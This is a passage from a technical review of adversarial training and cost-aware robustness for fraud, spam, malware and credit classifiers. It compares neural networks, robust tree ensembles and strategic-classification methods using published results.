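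The new method was more accurate than the old one at every budget tested, with and without an attack. On IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell steeply for budgets below $1, levelled off while a larger budget gave the attacker nothing new to buy, and fell again once the attacker could afford the more expensive email domains. The flat stretch suggests that the fractional changes still in the region did little harm in practice.

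The table shows TabNet's accuracy before and after this training. Bank Account Fraud contains a million credit applications, and the card purchases are simulated. Attackers alter only fraudulent records, so I have added the share of fraudsters who would need to disguise their records for this training to reduce total mistakes.

| Dataset and budget | Undefended: no attack | Undefended: attacked | Trained: no attack | Trained: attacked | Break-even share |
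|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0% | 40.1% | 74.9% | 72.6% | 11% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | 75.5% | 48.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% | 17% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 84% |

On IEEE-CIS, the trained network loses 4.1 points without an attack and gains 32.5 points under one, so it does better overall if more than about 4.1 / (4.1 + 32.5) = 11% of fraudsters adapt. On the simulated purchases, the defence loses 10.3 points without an attack and gains only 2.0 under one, which raises the threshold to about 84%.

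Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues balanced each dataset to contain equal numbers of honest and fraudulent records, and these shares depend on that balance. In real payment data, honest customers far outnumber thieves, so false alarms would matter much more. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy could cost more than the attacks would.

Large budgets also made training unstable. With a $100 budget on IEEE-CIS, accuracy under attack rose from 51.5% after the first pass to 61.2% after 15, then fell back to 52.1% after 30. The remedy was to stop training earlier, so a defender who uses the method needs to test the network against the slow search during training as well as at the end.

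The same paper transfers part of the network's robustness to tree ensembles, but it trains only against flat budgets and leaves profit-based training and the effect of wrong prices to future work.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or extended the profit-based training. Researchers still use adversarial training on financial data, but mostly against attackers who pay nothing, as in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses attacks from image research, including one that pushes a share of the features to their extreme values regardless of what that would cost an applicant.

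*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) trains networks to detect crime in graphs of financial data. It trains them against a flat budget, set as a share of the graph's structure that the attacker may alter rather than as a sum of money. An attack with a 10% budget lowered the undefended network's precision-recall score from 99% to 80%. Adversarially trained networks still scored about 88% under the same attack, and lost almost nothing when there was no attack. Training against a budget of only 0.5% gave most of the benefit.

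That differs from the 2023 results, where flat-budget training stopped protecting the network soon after the attacker exceeded the assumed budget. One possible reason is that a larger budget for graph changes allows more changes of the same kind, whereas an extra $20 on IEEE-CIS lets the attacker buy a new card, and a network trained at a lower budget has learned to rely on the card.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on the masked baseline. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, they calculated the least effort needed to evade four ordinary phishing detectors that were 93% to 96.5% accurate. They counted a change that a phisher can make within a day as one unit of effort, and a change that takes weeks as four. The median effort was two units for every detector, and over 80% of the changes involved just three low-effort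 features.

Dropping features helped only if it removed all the important ones that are cheap to change. One reduced set consisted mostly of features that are expensive to change, such as a site's traffic and the age of its domain, but the median attack cost stayed at two because the set kept the security certificate, which a phisher can get for free.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that switching to a different type of classifier can't prevent low-cost evasion unless the features or their costs also change. They prove that if a given share of detected sites can evade a classifier with one change at the lowest price, then at least that share have a minimum evasion cost no higher than that price. This is true almost by definition, and the share still depends on how the classifier uses its features. If a classifier were trained to ignore the certificate, the features and their costs would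 stay the same, but a phisher could no longer evade it by changing the certificate. The finding is therefore a good reason to mask features that any attacker can afford to change. Adversarial training would then only need to determine how much the classifier relies on features that only some attackers can afford to change.

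## Training tree ensembles with feature costs

The 2023 training methods rely on gradients, so a bank that runs XGBoost or a random forest can't use them directly. In 2021, Chen and colleagues published a way to train trees against an attacker for whom some changes are cheaper than others. Their method accounts for the attacker when choosing where to split the data, the basic step in growing a tree.

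### Choosing a split under attack

Ordinary training grows each tree from the top down. At every node, it tries each feature and each threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. It judges a split by its gain,

$$\text{gain} = s(I) - s(I_L, I_R),$$

where I is the set of training records at the node, I_L and I_R are the records on either side of the threshold, and s is a score that rises as the groups become more mixed.

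Robust training uses the gain that is left after the attacker has done as much damage as he can. The limits set by the cost categories, l for lowering a feature and h for raising it, form a box around every record. For each candidate threshold η, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Find the records that could cross the threshold, which are those between η − h and η + l.
2. Take these records one at a time and put each on whichever side gives the worse score.
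3. Calculate the gain from the resulting groups.

It then chooses the split with the highest worst-case gain. The second step is a shortcut, because 20 uncertain records already allow more than a million arrangements.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six points, for which the values here are invented. Suppose a feature is 1, 2, 3 and 8 for four harmless links, and 9 and 11 for two spam links. The attacker can lower it by up to 2 and raise it by up to 1. The score for a split is the average Gini impurity of its two groups, weighted by size, where a group with a share p of spam has impurity 2p(1 − p). Before any split, the impurity is 0.444.

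A threshold of 8.5 separates the classes perfectly. But the harmless link at 8 could rise to 9, and the spam link at 9 could fall to 7. The algorithm first places the harmless link on the right, where it mixes with spam. The spam link would then give a score of 0.417 on the left and 0.222 on the right, so the algorithm puts it on the left. The gain falls from 0.444 to 0.028.

With a threshold of 5.5, the nearest links are at 3 and 8, and neither can cross the threshold. This split always groups one harmless link with the spam, but an attack can't make it worse.

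| Threshold | Gain without attack | Links that can cross | Worst-case gain | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.444 | 8 and 9 | 0.028 | 4 of 6 |
| 5.5 | 0.222 | none | 0.222 | 5 of 6 |

No other threshold has a worst-case gain above 0.044, so robust training chooses 5.5.

The example also shows a weakness of the box, which lets harmless links move even though nobody wants a harmless link to look like spam. If only spammers alter their links, the 8.5 threshold gets five of six links right under attack, the same as the 5.5 threshold, and all six right without an attack. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that keeps harmless records fixed, but their Twitter experiment applies the same box to every record.

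They first tested the algorithm without feature costs. They compared it with Robust Trees, a method Hongge Chen's group published in 2019 that tries only four arrangements of the uncertain records. On four benchmark datasets, the new algorithm found a more damaging arrangement than Robust Trees did for at least 88% of the splits. When both methods trained against an L-infinity attacker, the new one increased the average distance needed for evasion by a factor of 1.25 for boosted trees and 1.7 for random forests.

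### The Twitter spam-link experiment

The main test of the costs used 25 features of links posted on Twitter, about 44% of which were spam. There were about 296,000 links for training and 127,000 for testing. Chen and colleagues turned their cost categories into 19 boxes in four families. Boxes in the same family have the same proportions but different sizes. For comparison, they also trained one ordinary model and three L-infinity models. The L-infinity models used Robust Trees and limited how far each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, could change to 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1.

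They then ran the exact attack on every model, using four sets of feature costs that match the four families. The first set, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, is the one used earlier to measure the cost of attacks on the ordinary model. The table shows the average minimum cost of evasion for selected models, in order of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | False positives | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
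|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| M10 (cost box) | 98.51% | 1.84% | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| M6 (cost box) | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| M2 (cost box) | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| M13 (cost box) | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
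| L-infinity, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that M2 costs 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model on the first list, and that M6 beats the 0.03 L-infinity model on accuracy, false positives and all four evasion costs. They conclude that training with costs gives better and more robust models than training with an L-infinity limit.

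### The L-infinity models were the hardest to evade

The full table supports a weaker conclusion, though this is an interpretation of the figures that Chen and colleagues do not offer. The L-infinity models with limits of 0.05 and 0.1 cost more to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models on all four price lists. On the first list, the L-infinity models increased the evasion cost 13.3-fold and 15.6-fold, compared with 10.6-fold for M2. Four of the cost-aware models also have lower accuracy and more false positives than the 0.05 model.

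In exchange, the L-infinity models raise more false alarms. M13 and the 0.05 model are almost equally accurate, but the 0.05 model blocks about 970 more harmless links in the test set and misses about 930 fewer spam links. This difference is partly due to where each model's threshold lies. When both thresholds are set to block 1% of harmless links, the 0.05 model catches 79.1% of spam and M13 catches 77.5%. At 5%, M13 catches slightly more. But moving a threshold also changes the cost of evasion, so these figures don't establish which model would be harder to evade at the same false alarm rate.

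M6 outperforms the 0.03 model, but the costs may not be the reason. Chen and colleagues argue that an L-infinity limit makes robustness harder to achieve because it lets the attacker move every feature equally far. But M6 allows moves of 0.09, 0.06 or 0.03, depending on the category, so its box contains the entire 0.03 box. M6 therefore trained against a stronger attacker and was still more accurate. Its better splitting algorithm is a likely reason, since the L-infinity models used the older one. Separating the two effects would require running the new algorithm on the Twitter data with an L-infinity box, and Chen and colleagues report no such run.

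The comparison is also uneven in other ways. There were nineteen cost settings and only three L-infinity settings, so cost-based training had more chances to produce a good result. The smallest L-infinity limit was 0.03, so there is no L-infinity model with accuracy similar to that of M6 or M10. The ordinary model had 30 trees and the others had 150 deeper ones, so some of the 10.6-fold increase could be due to model size.

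A larger box didn't reliably give more protection either. In the first family, the cost of evasion on the matching price list peaked at 0.106 for M2 and fell to 0.034 for M5, whose box is more than twice as wide. A defender therefore can't assume that training with the attacker's true limits will give the best defence against that attacker.

M6 multiplied the cost of evasion by roughly 8 to 10, but it lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and tripled the false alarm rate. The experiment shows that robust splitting with a cost box can work well, but it does not show that using feature costs worked better than using a norm.

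### One budget for the whole attack

A box limits each feature separately, so it ignores the attacker's total spending. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) had already trained trees against an attacker with a single total budget. It defines the attacker by a list of rules, each stating which feature he can change, by how much, from which starting values and at what cost. In the data on credit-card defaults, for example, he can raise the amount of credit given by 20,000 Taiwan dollars if it is below 200,000, or shorten a recent payment delay by a month. Each change costs 10 units, so a budget of 60 allows six. The costs are invented, but the rules could use real ones, and they can also handle categorical features.

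At each candidate split, TREANT sorts the records into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the predictions for the two sides, $y_l$ and $y_r$, to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{left}} \ell(y_l, y) + \sum_{\text{right}} \ell(y_r, y) + \sum_{\text{uncertain}} \max\{\ell(y_l, y),\, \ell(y_r, y)\}.$$

For the usual losses this problem is convex, so a solver can find the best predictions for that split without trying every arrangement of the records or placing them greedily.

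A split that is safe when the algorithm chooses it can become unsafe as the tree grows, because the attacker sees the finished tree. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven records and squared error. After the first split, the tree predicts −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right. The attacker does the most damage by pushing a record with a true value of 0 to the right, for a total loss of 3.7. A second split then divides the right side into predictions of 1 and 2. This would lower the loss if the attacker still pushed the record right, but the attacker now does better by leaving it on the left, which raises the loss to 3.75.

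TREANT prevents this with a rule called attack invariance, which forbids a new split from giving the attacker a better option than the one TREANT has already accounted for. In the example, the rule changes the prediction of 1 to 1.5, and the loss falls to 3. TREANT also tracks what the attacker has spent on each record on the way down the tree. Chen and colleagues' algorithm judges each split separately and has neither safeguard.

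Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of these trees with Robust Trees and with an older method that adds successful attacks to the training data. They tested every relevant attack, so the results can't be due to a weak search for attacks. On the credit-card data, against the attacker with the largest budget, TREANT scored 0.744 for ranking defaulters above other customers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The other two methods scored 0.613 and 0.622. Training against half the attacker's real budget, or even less, often gave nearly the same protection, which would help a bank that doesn't know the budget.

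TREANT's drawback is that it trains slowly. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) needed about 48 minutes to train a TREANT forest on a dataset of 351 records. GROOT, a method for L-infinity attackers, took half a second. On a sample of 10,000 IEEE-CIS payments, TREANT consistently exceeded the 48 hours allowed for tuning, training and checking.

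### When the attacker can only add

Sometimes a feature is very easy to change in one direction and close to impossible to change in the other. For example, an attacker can easily add code to malware but can hardly remove any. In 2018, Incer and colleagues proposed monotone classifiers for this case. A monotone malware detector never lowers its score when a feature increases, so adding code can't make a program look safer. In terms of the box, the attacker can increase a feature without limit but can't decrease it.

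*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares this with the other way to get a guarantee, the masked baseline, which uses only features that are hard for the attacker to change. The paper also proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. Its system, ERDALT, learns the transformation together with the classifier.

The guarantee weakens detection because harmless features can no longer count in a program's favour. Incer and colleagues reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found a larger loss on Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, then updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, mostly those each detector classified with the least confidence. Their attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from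 harmless apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the last column, attackers altered every malicious app until the detector classified it confidently enough not to send it to an analyst.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that could evade | F1, all malware altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (ordinary boosted trees) | 38.1 | 100% | 5.4 |
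| Forest hardened against norm-bounded attacks | 24.2 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the monotone rule | 48.1 | 96.5% | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

The hardened forest lost as much accuracy as the monotone trees but gained no protection, because it was trained against the wrong attack, small changes in any direction. MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' detector, is a neural network rather than a tree ensemble. It uses the name of every feature, including ones that first appeared after training, and keeps only the strongest evidence of each kind, so harmless code can't dilute the evidence of malware. The monotone rule still lowers its score by almost ten points.

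These guarantees cover only additions, so they don't help against a malware author who disguises or removes features, or a thief who switches from one card type to another, since card types have no order. Spam links are a better fit. By Chen and colleagues' ratings, a spammer can raise 20 of the 25 features and lower four others, all at negligible cost. A detector that is monotone in the right direction for each of these 24 features would make all those changes useless and leave the spammer only the more costly ones. Chen and colleagues didn't include such a detector among their baselines.

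### Borrowing robustness from a neural network

The second 2023 paper by Kireev and colleagues, which introduced the tighter training region, leaves the tree algorithm alone and changes the data it receives. It does this with embeddings, which replace each category with a short list of numbers. The method has three stages:

1. Train a neural network in alternation, updating its later layers on unaltered records and its embeddings on attacked ones. The embeddings then have to provide the robustness.
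2. Merge embeddings that lie very close together into one.
3. Train an ordinary forest or boosted ensemble on the merged embeddings.

Merging is necessary because a tree can split two different values however close they are. If two cheap email domains have identical embeddings, no tree can separate them, and a thief gains nothing by switching between them. A domain that costs $50 can keep its own embedding and still count as evidence of an honest customer. Numeric features are first sorted into ten bins, then go through the same process.

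The table shows the accuracy of LightGBM with and without the embeddings, against attackers with a flat budget. The last column gives the break-even share of fraudsters who adapt, calculated the same way as for the neural networks.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: attacked | Embeddings: no attack | Embeddings: attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 7% |
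| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 57% |

On IEEE-CIS, a random forest trained with feature costs did better still, with 81.0% accuracy both with and without an attack. A forest trained against an L-infinity attacker also lost no accuracy under attack, but it reached only 69.0%. This is stronger evidence for using feature costs than the Twitter experiment, because the norm-trained forest is less accurate in both cases. Like the Twitter experiment, it isn't a clean test, because the two forests were trained by different methods as well as against different attackers.

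The forest's accuracy doesn't change at all under attack, so the forest may have learned to ignore the features the thief can change. A masked forest would ignore them with much less effort. Kireev and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a masked forest, so it's unclear how much of the 81.0% accuracy comes from information that masking would discard, such as the expensive email domains.

The method is fast enough for large datasets. On IEEE-CIS, training the embeddings took 9.5 minutes and the boosted trees a few seconds more, while an earlier method for L1 attackers took almost four hours. But Kireev and colleagues didn't compare the embeddings with TREANT or cost boxes, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare their cost boxes with TREANT, so a bank can't tell from these papers which of the three methods would protect it best at a given accuracy.

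### Robust trees in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on tree ensembles has mostly returned to distance limits. Gerlach and colleagues cite both the cost boxes and the EPFL work on attack costs, but they compare training methods only under L-infinity because it is the most studied. On IEEE-CIS, their attacker could change each feature by just 0.00015, far too little to switch a card or device. An ordinary random forest still fell from 77% accuracy to 10%, while GROOT's accuracy under attack was 76%. They had chosen that limit because attacks within it overturned about a tenth of another ordinary forest's correct decisions, so the damage evidently depends heavily on how the forest is tuned.

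*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tries a simpler defence for security classifiers by adding attacked copies of records, equal to a quarter of the original set, to XGBoost's training data. This lowered accuracy without an attack by only 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy under attack still dropped to 32% at a distance of 0.167 and to 7% at 0.3.

Some ensembles may not need robust training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests an ordinary random forest and XGBoost as network intrusion detectors, and lets the attacker change only the features he controls. Both detectors caught more than 99% of attacks when he could move those features by up to 0.5. To check that this result was not due to a weak attack search, the study also ran the exact attack on trees under the same limits, and it almost never succeeded. A defender could run the same check with feature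 costs before giving up any accuracy for robust training.

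## When the defender's picture of the attacker is wrong

Every defence described so far trains against an assumed attacker, and the real one will differ. Training within a norm ball, for example, assumes that equal distances take equal effort. A list of dollar prices is usually a better guess, but the defender still needs to know what happens if some prices are wrong.

### Why low estimates are safe in principle

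Kireev and colleagues say that defenders need only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. They don't prove this, but the proof is short. Let c be the true cost, ĉ the defender's estimate and ε the attacker's budget, and suppose ĉ is never higher than c.

1. Take any record x' that the attacker can afford, so c(x, x') ≤ ε.
2. The estimate is no higher, so ĉ(x, x') ≤ c(x, x') ≤ ε.
3. The record x' therefore lies inside the region that the defender set out to protect, which contains every feasible record with ĉ(x, x') ≤ ε.

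The argument also works for an attacker who wants a profit of at least τ, if the defender's estimate of the gain, ĝ, is not too low and her estimate of the margin, τ̂, is not too high:

$$\hat c(x,x') \le c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau \le \hat g(x) - \hat\tau.$$

The defender should therefore err toward low estimates of the attacker's costs and profit margins and high estimates of his budgets and gains. If she is unsure whether he can change a feature, she should assume that he can.

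The same reasoning applies to a measured cost of evasion. If an exact search finds that the cheapest evasion costs $12 at the estimated prices, the real attacker has to pay at least $12.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof shows that the attacker can't leave the region, but the classifier may still be wrong at some points inside it, because adversarial training doesn't try them all. If the classifier is a tree ensemble, the defender can check for remaining evasions by running the exact attack on each test record. With a neural network, she usually knows only that her own search didn't find any.

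A single overestimate can also break the guarantee. Suppose a bank cautiously halves its prices for a new device and email domain to $0.05 and $0.10, but keeps its card price at $20 even though thieves now pay $5. A thief with $10 can change all three features for $5.30 ($0.10 + $0.20 + $5). The bank's $10 region includes no card changes, so its caution about the other two prices doesn't help. Training could even make the attack easier, because a classifier that learns to rely less on the device and email may rely more on the card.

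Estimates that are far too low can instead stop the classifier from using any feature the attacker can change. Cutting every price to a third has the same effect as tripling the budget, so a bank that does this to the IEEE-CIS prices and assumes a $10 budget is in effect defending against a thief with $30. That thief can set all three changeable features as he likes, since together they cost $20.30. To withstand him, the classifier must ignore those features and give the same answer to every record with the same fixed ones.

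At best, the bank then ends up with the masked baseline and loses seven percentage points of accuracy to prevent a purchase that a thief with $10 can't afford.

### When honest applicants respond too

In fraud detection, honest customers have no reason to disguise their payments, so underestimating the cost of disguise may reduce accuracy but doesn't help the thief. Lending is different because reliable borrowers also pay to improve their records. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that in this setting even a small error in the cost estimate, in either direction, can ruin a classifier.

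The result depends on several assumptions. The lender chooses one linear classifier and can't revise it later. Every applicant knows the rule, wants approval and changes his record only if that costs less than approval is worth to him. The change doesn't affect whether he repays. Its cost depends on a norm of the change, with a matrix that sets how much each feature costs to change. The lender is unsure only about this matrix.

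Suppose a lender approves borrowers based on a single credit score. Approval is worth $1,000 to every borrower, and the lender believes that raising the score costs $100 a point. All unreliable borrowers score 49 and all reliable ones score 51. The lender sets the cutoff at 60 because it expects reliable borrowers to pay $900 for the nine points they need, and unreliable borrowers to decline to pay $1,100 for eleven.

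| True price per point | Cost to a reliable borrower | Cost to an unreliable borrower | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | $1,100 | only the reliable |
| $80 | $720 | $880 | everyone |
| $125 | $1,125 | $1,375 | nobody |

Assuming a low price doesn't solve this. A lender who assumed $80 might set the cutoff at 62.5. If the true price were $100, reliable borrowers would need to spend $1,150 to reach that cutoff, so the lender would reject all of them along with the unreliable borrowers. Kireev and colleagues' lower bound therefore still protects the lender from unreliable borrowers, but it doesn't prevent the lender from rejecting reliable ones.

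The closer the two groups are, the smaller the error that causes this. With scores of 49.9 and 50.1, a 2% error in either direction is enough. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two costs with different matrices, there is a population like this one. Each cost has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one cost gets an entire group wrong under the other.

That population is a worst case, built to exploit the error. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a more ordinary one, with two equally large groups whose features follow bell curves. With one feature, their formula for the accuracy becomes

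$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-e}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{d+e}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Here d is half the distance between the group averages, σ is the standard deviation within each group, and e is the lender's error in predicting how far applicants will move. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the groups average 40 and 60 points, σ is 5, and approval is again worth $1,000. A lender who knows the price gets 97.7% of decisions right.

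| Assumed price per point | True price per point | Error in how far applicants move | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | 2.5 points | 96.3% |
| $100 | $50 | 10 points | 75.0% |
| $1,000 | $500 | 1 point | 97.5% |

In this population, a 20% drop in price lowers the lender's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so small errors don't always do much damage. The last two rows have the same percentage error in the price, but it does far more damage when the feature is cheap, because applicants can move it much further. Errors across many features can also add up. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's examples, the added error rate rises towards 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

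### Choosing a rule for a range of costs

Their remedy is to choose the classifier that does best under the worst cost in a plausible set C:

$$\min_\beta \ \max_{c \in C} \ R^c(\beta),$$

where β is the classifier's list of weights and R is its average loss after applicants respond. For a linear classifier, the cost affects the loss only through one number, the largest increase in score that an applicant would pay for. The method can therefore find the worst cost by checking the values of this number at which some record's loss changes. It then adjusts the weights against that cost and repeats. A penalty on the same number discourages reliance on cheap features and makes the problem convex, so the method provably approaches the best worst-case result for the penalised loss.

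In the one-score example, suppose the lender knows only that a point costs between $80 and $125 and that 80% of applicants are reliable. With a cutoff of 60, it could reject all the reliable applicants, an error rate of 80%. With a cutoff of 58.5, reliable applicants need to spend at most $937.50 and always pass. Unreliable applicants pass only if a point costs less than about $105, so the error rate is at most 20%. Approving everyone has the same worst case, but the 58.5 cutoff produces no errors if a point costs more than about $105.

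Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give no guarantee if the true cost lies outside the set. They conjecture that performance would worsen gradually, but their paper is purely theoretical.

For fraud, where only the attacker changes his records, this remedy is usually the same as using a lower bound for each price. If each price has its own range, the worst case for the defender is that every price is at the bottom of its range. She can do better only if she knows that some prices can't be low at the same time.

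A lender that can frequently update its classifier can also learn applicants' costs from how they respond. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes one-shot methods from those that learn over several rounds. In a simulation on real credit data, *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) studies a lender that doesn't know applicants' costs. The lender tries slightly altered classifiers and uses the resulting losses to decide how to adjust. In practice, such experiments mean approving some bad loans.

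The lender's own decisions can also make what it has learned out of date. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that made admissions tests optional. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Their method chooses this year's rule while allowing for a range of costs next year that depends on that rule.

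In simulations based partly on admissions data, the method did somewhat worse in the first year but had a lower total loss, partly because the first rule changed later costs in a way that discouraged gaming. A bank could see a similar effect if thieves bid up the price of whatever its classifier relies on. But the method assumes that the decision-maker knows this year's costs exactly, which a bank rarely does.

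### Can unrealistic training stop real attacks?

Norm training would still be useful if it protected classifiers against attackers with quite different costs. Tong, Li and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). The main real attack they used, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, then runs the file in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious.

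They hardened each detector by attacking it, adding the successful evasions to the training data, retraining and repeating. One version used EvadeML itself on 40 malicious files. Another used a simplified attack that edits the features directly, with a penalty on the squared L2 distance, which is the same for every change to a yes-or-no feature. The table shows how many of 100 other malicious files EvadeML then failed to disguise.

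| Detector | No hardening | Simplified attack | Simplified attack, key features frozen | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |

Defending against the simplified attack fully protected PDFRate, but many files could still evade the two structural detectors. Tong and colleagues closed most of that gap by freezing what they call conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, such as the object that launches a malicious script. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved, and seven of Hidost's 961.

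This result seems to conflict with the lower-bound argument. Freezing a feature sets its cost to infinity, which gives the training attack fewer options, yet the detectors became more robust. A likely reason is that the training attack finds only a few evasions for each file. If it can delete the script, it may keep producing harmless files that no attacker would send, so the detector never trains on evasions that would work. Low cost estimates are safe only if training makes the detector robust to all the changes they allow, and here it apparently didn't.

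Detectors trained on one real attack could miss others. Tong and colleagues tested the EvadeML-trained detectors against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features to a file. In most cases these detectors caught none of the altered files, while the detectors trained with frozen features caught all of them. Another attack disguised telltale names inside the PDF by writing them in hexadecimal code. The EvadeML-trained PDFRate caught about 30% of those files, and the version trained on the simplified attack caught all of them.

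The simplified attack made PDFRate less accurate on unaltered files, mainly at low false alarm rates, which matter most for a detector that screens millions of harmless files.

### Why the answer differs by domain

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran a similar comparison in three domains:

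- **Text.** The unrealistic attack adds typos, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", while the realistic one replaces words with synonyms.
- **Botnet traffic.** The unrealistic attack is PGD, and none of its records obeyed the known rules of network traffic. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent.
- **Windows malware.** The unrealistic attack is again PGD. The realistic one, AIMED, edits the program itself and checks that it still works.

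The table shows the accuracy of each classifier under the realistic attack.

| Task | No defence | Trained on the unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

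On botnet traffic, training on the unrealistic attack was the better choice because it gave the same protection as the realistic attack on all three datasets and did less harm to ordinary detection. On malware it gave almost no protection, even with four times as many training examples. An attack that obeyed the known rules of the malware features did no better, at 75.8%, so valid records weren't enough to provide protection.

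To explain this, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how similar two attacks are in the direction they move a record, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They also measured how far each attack moves the record, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants.

| Task | Similarity of direction | Distance, unrealistic attack | Distance, realistic attack |
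|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Both botnet attacks mainly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443, so a network that learned to rely less on it was protected against both. AIMED moved malware about 2,000 times as far as PGD did and in a different direction, with many changes to the list of system functions a program imports. The norm therefore greatly overestimated the cost of changes that the malware author could make easily, which breaks the lower-bound guarantee.

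Training on typos helped only a little, even though the two text attacks were at least as similar to each other in direction and distance as the botnet attacks were, so direction and distance can't fully explain the results. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the typos covered a smaller part of the space than the synonyms did, so training on typos left more of it uncovered.

The training methods also differed. The botnet network was trained against new attacks throughout, while the malware detector, a random forest, was retrained once on a fixed set of examples. The PGD examples in that set came from a substitute neural network. Weaker training may therefore explain some of the failure on malware. The detector trained on AIMED also had the advantage of being tested against AIMED, and Tong and colleagues' results suggest it might do much worse against a different attack.

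Coverage may also explain some of the earlier results. The wider L-infinity limits made Chen and colleagues' spam detectors expensive to evade on every price list, perhaps because those limits covered most of the cheap changes. The flat budgets that failed against profit-seekers on Home Credit covered too little. FraudBench's results don't show whether coverage matters in finance, because FraudBench tested defences only against attackers with a distance limit.

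### Betting on what the attacker wants

A defender can also be wrong about the attacker's goal. Ehrenberg and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 photographs to measure how much harm this mistake does. They trained one network against attackers who gain only when it classifies an animal as a vehicle or a vehicle as an animal, and compared it with a network given standard adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | Assumed attackers | Attacker who wants any error |
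|---|---|---|---|
| Against the assumed attackers | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Under attack, the narrower defence gains 6.0 percentage points if the defender's assumption is right and loses 12.1 if the attacker wants any error. If those are the only possibilities, the defender needs to be at least 67% sure of her assumption for the narrower defence to do better on average.

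The defender can hedge by training against other possible attackers some of the time. Ehrenberg and colleagues gave these alternatives up to 80% of the weight in experiments with attackers who wanted one particular wrong answer for each class. The hedged network still beat one with standard training when the main assumption about the attacker was right. When that assumption was wrong, hedging reduced the damage, but standard training remained better against the worst attacker overall.

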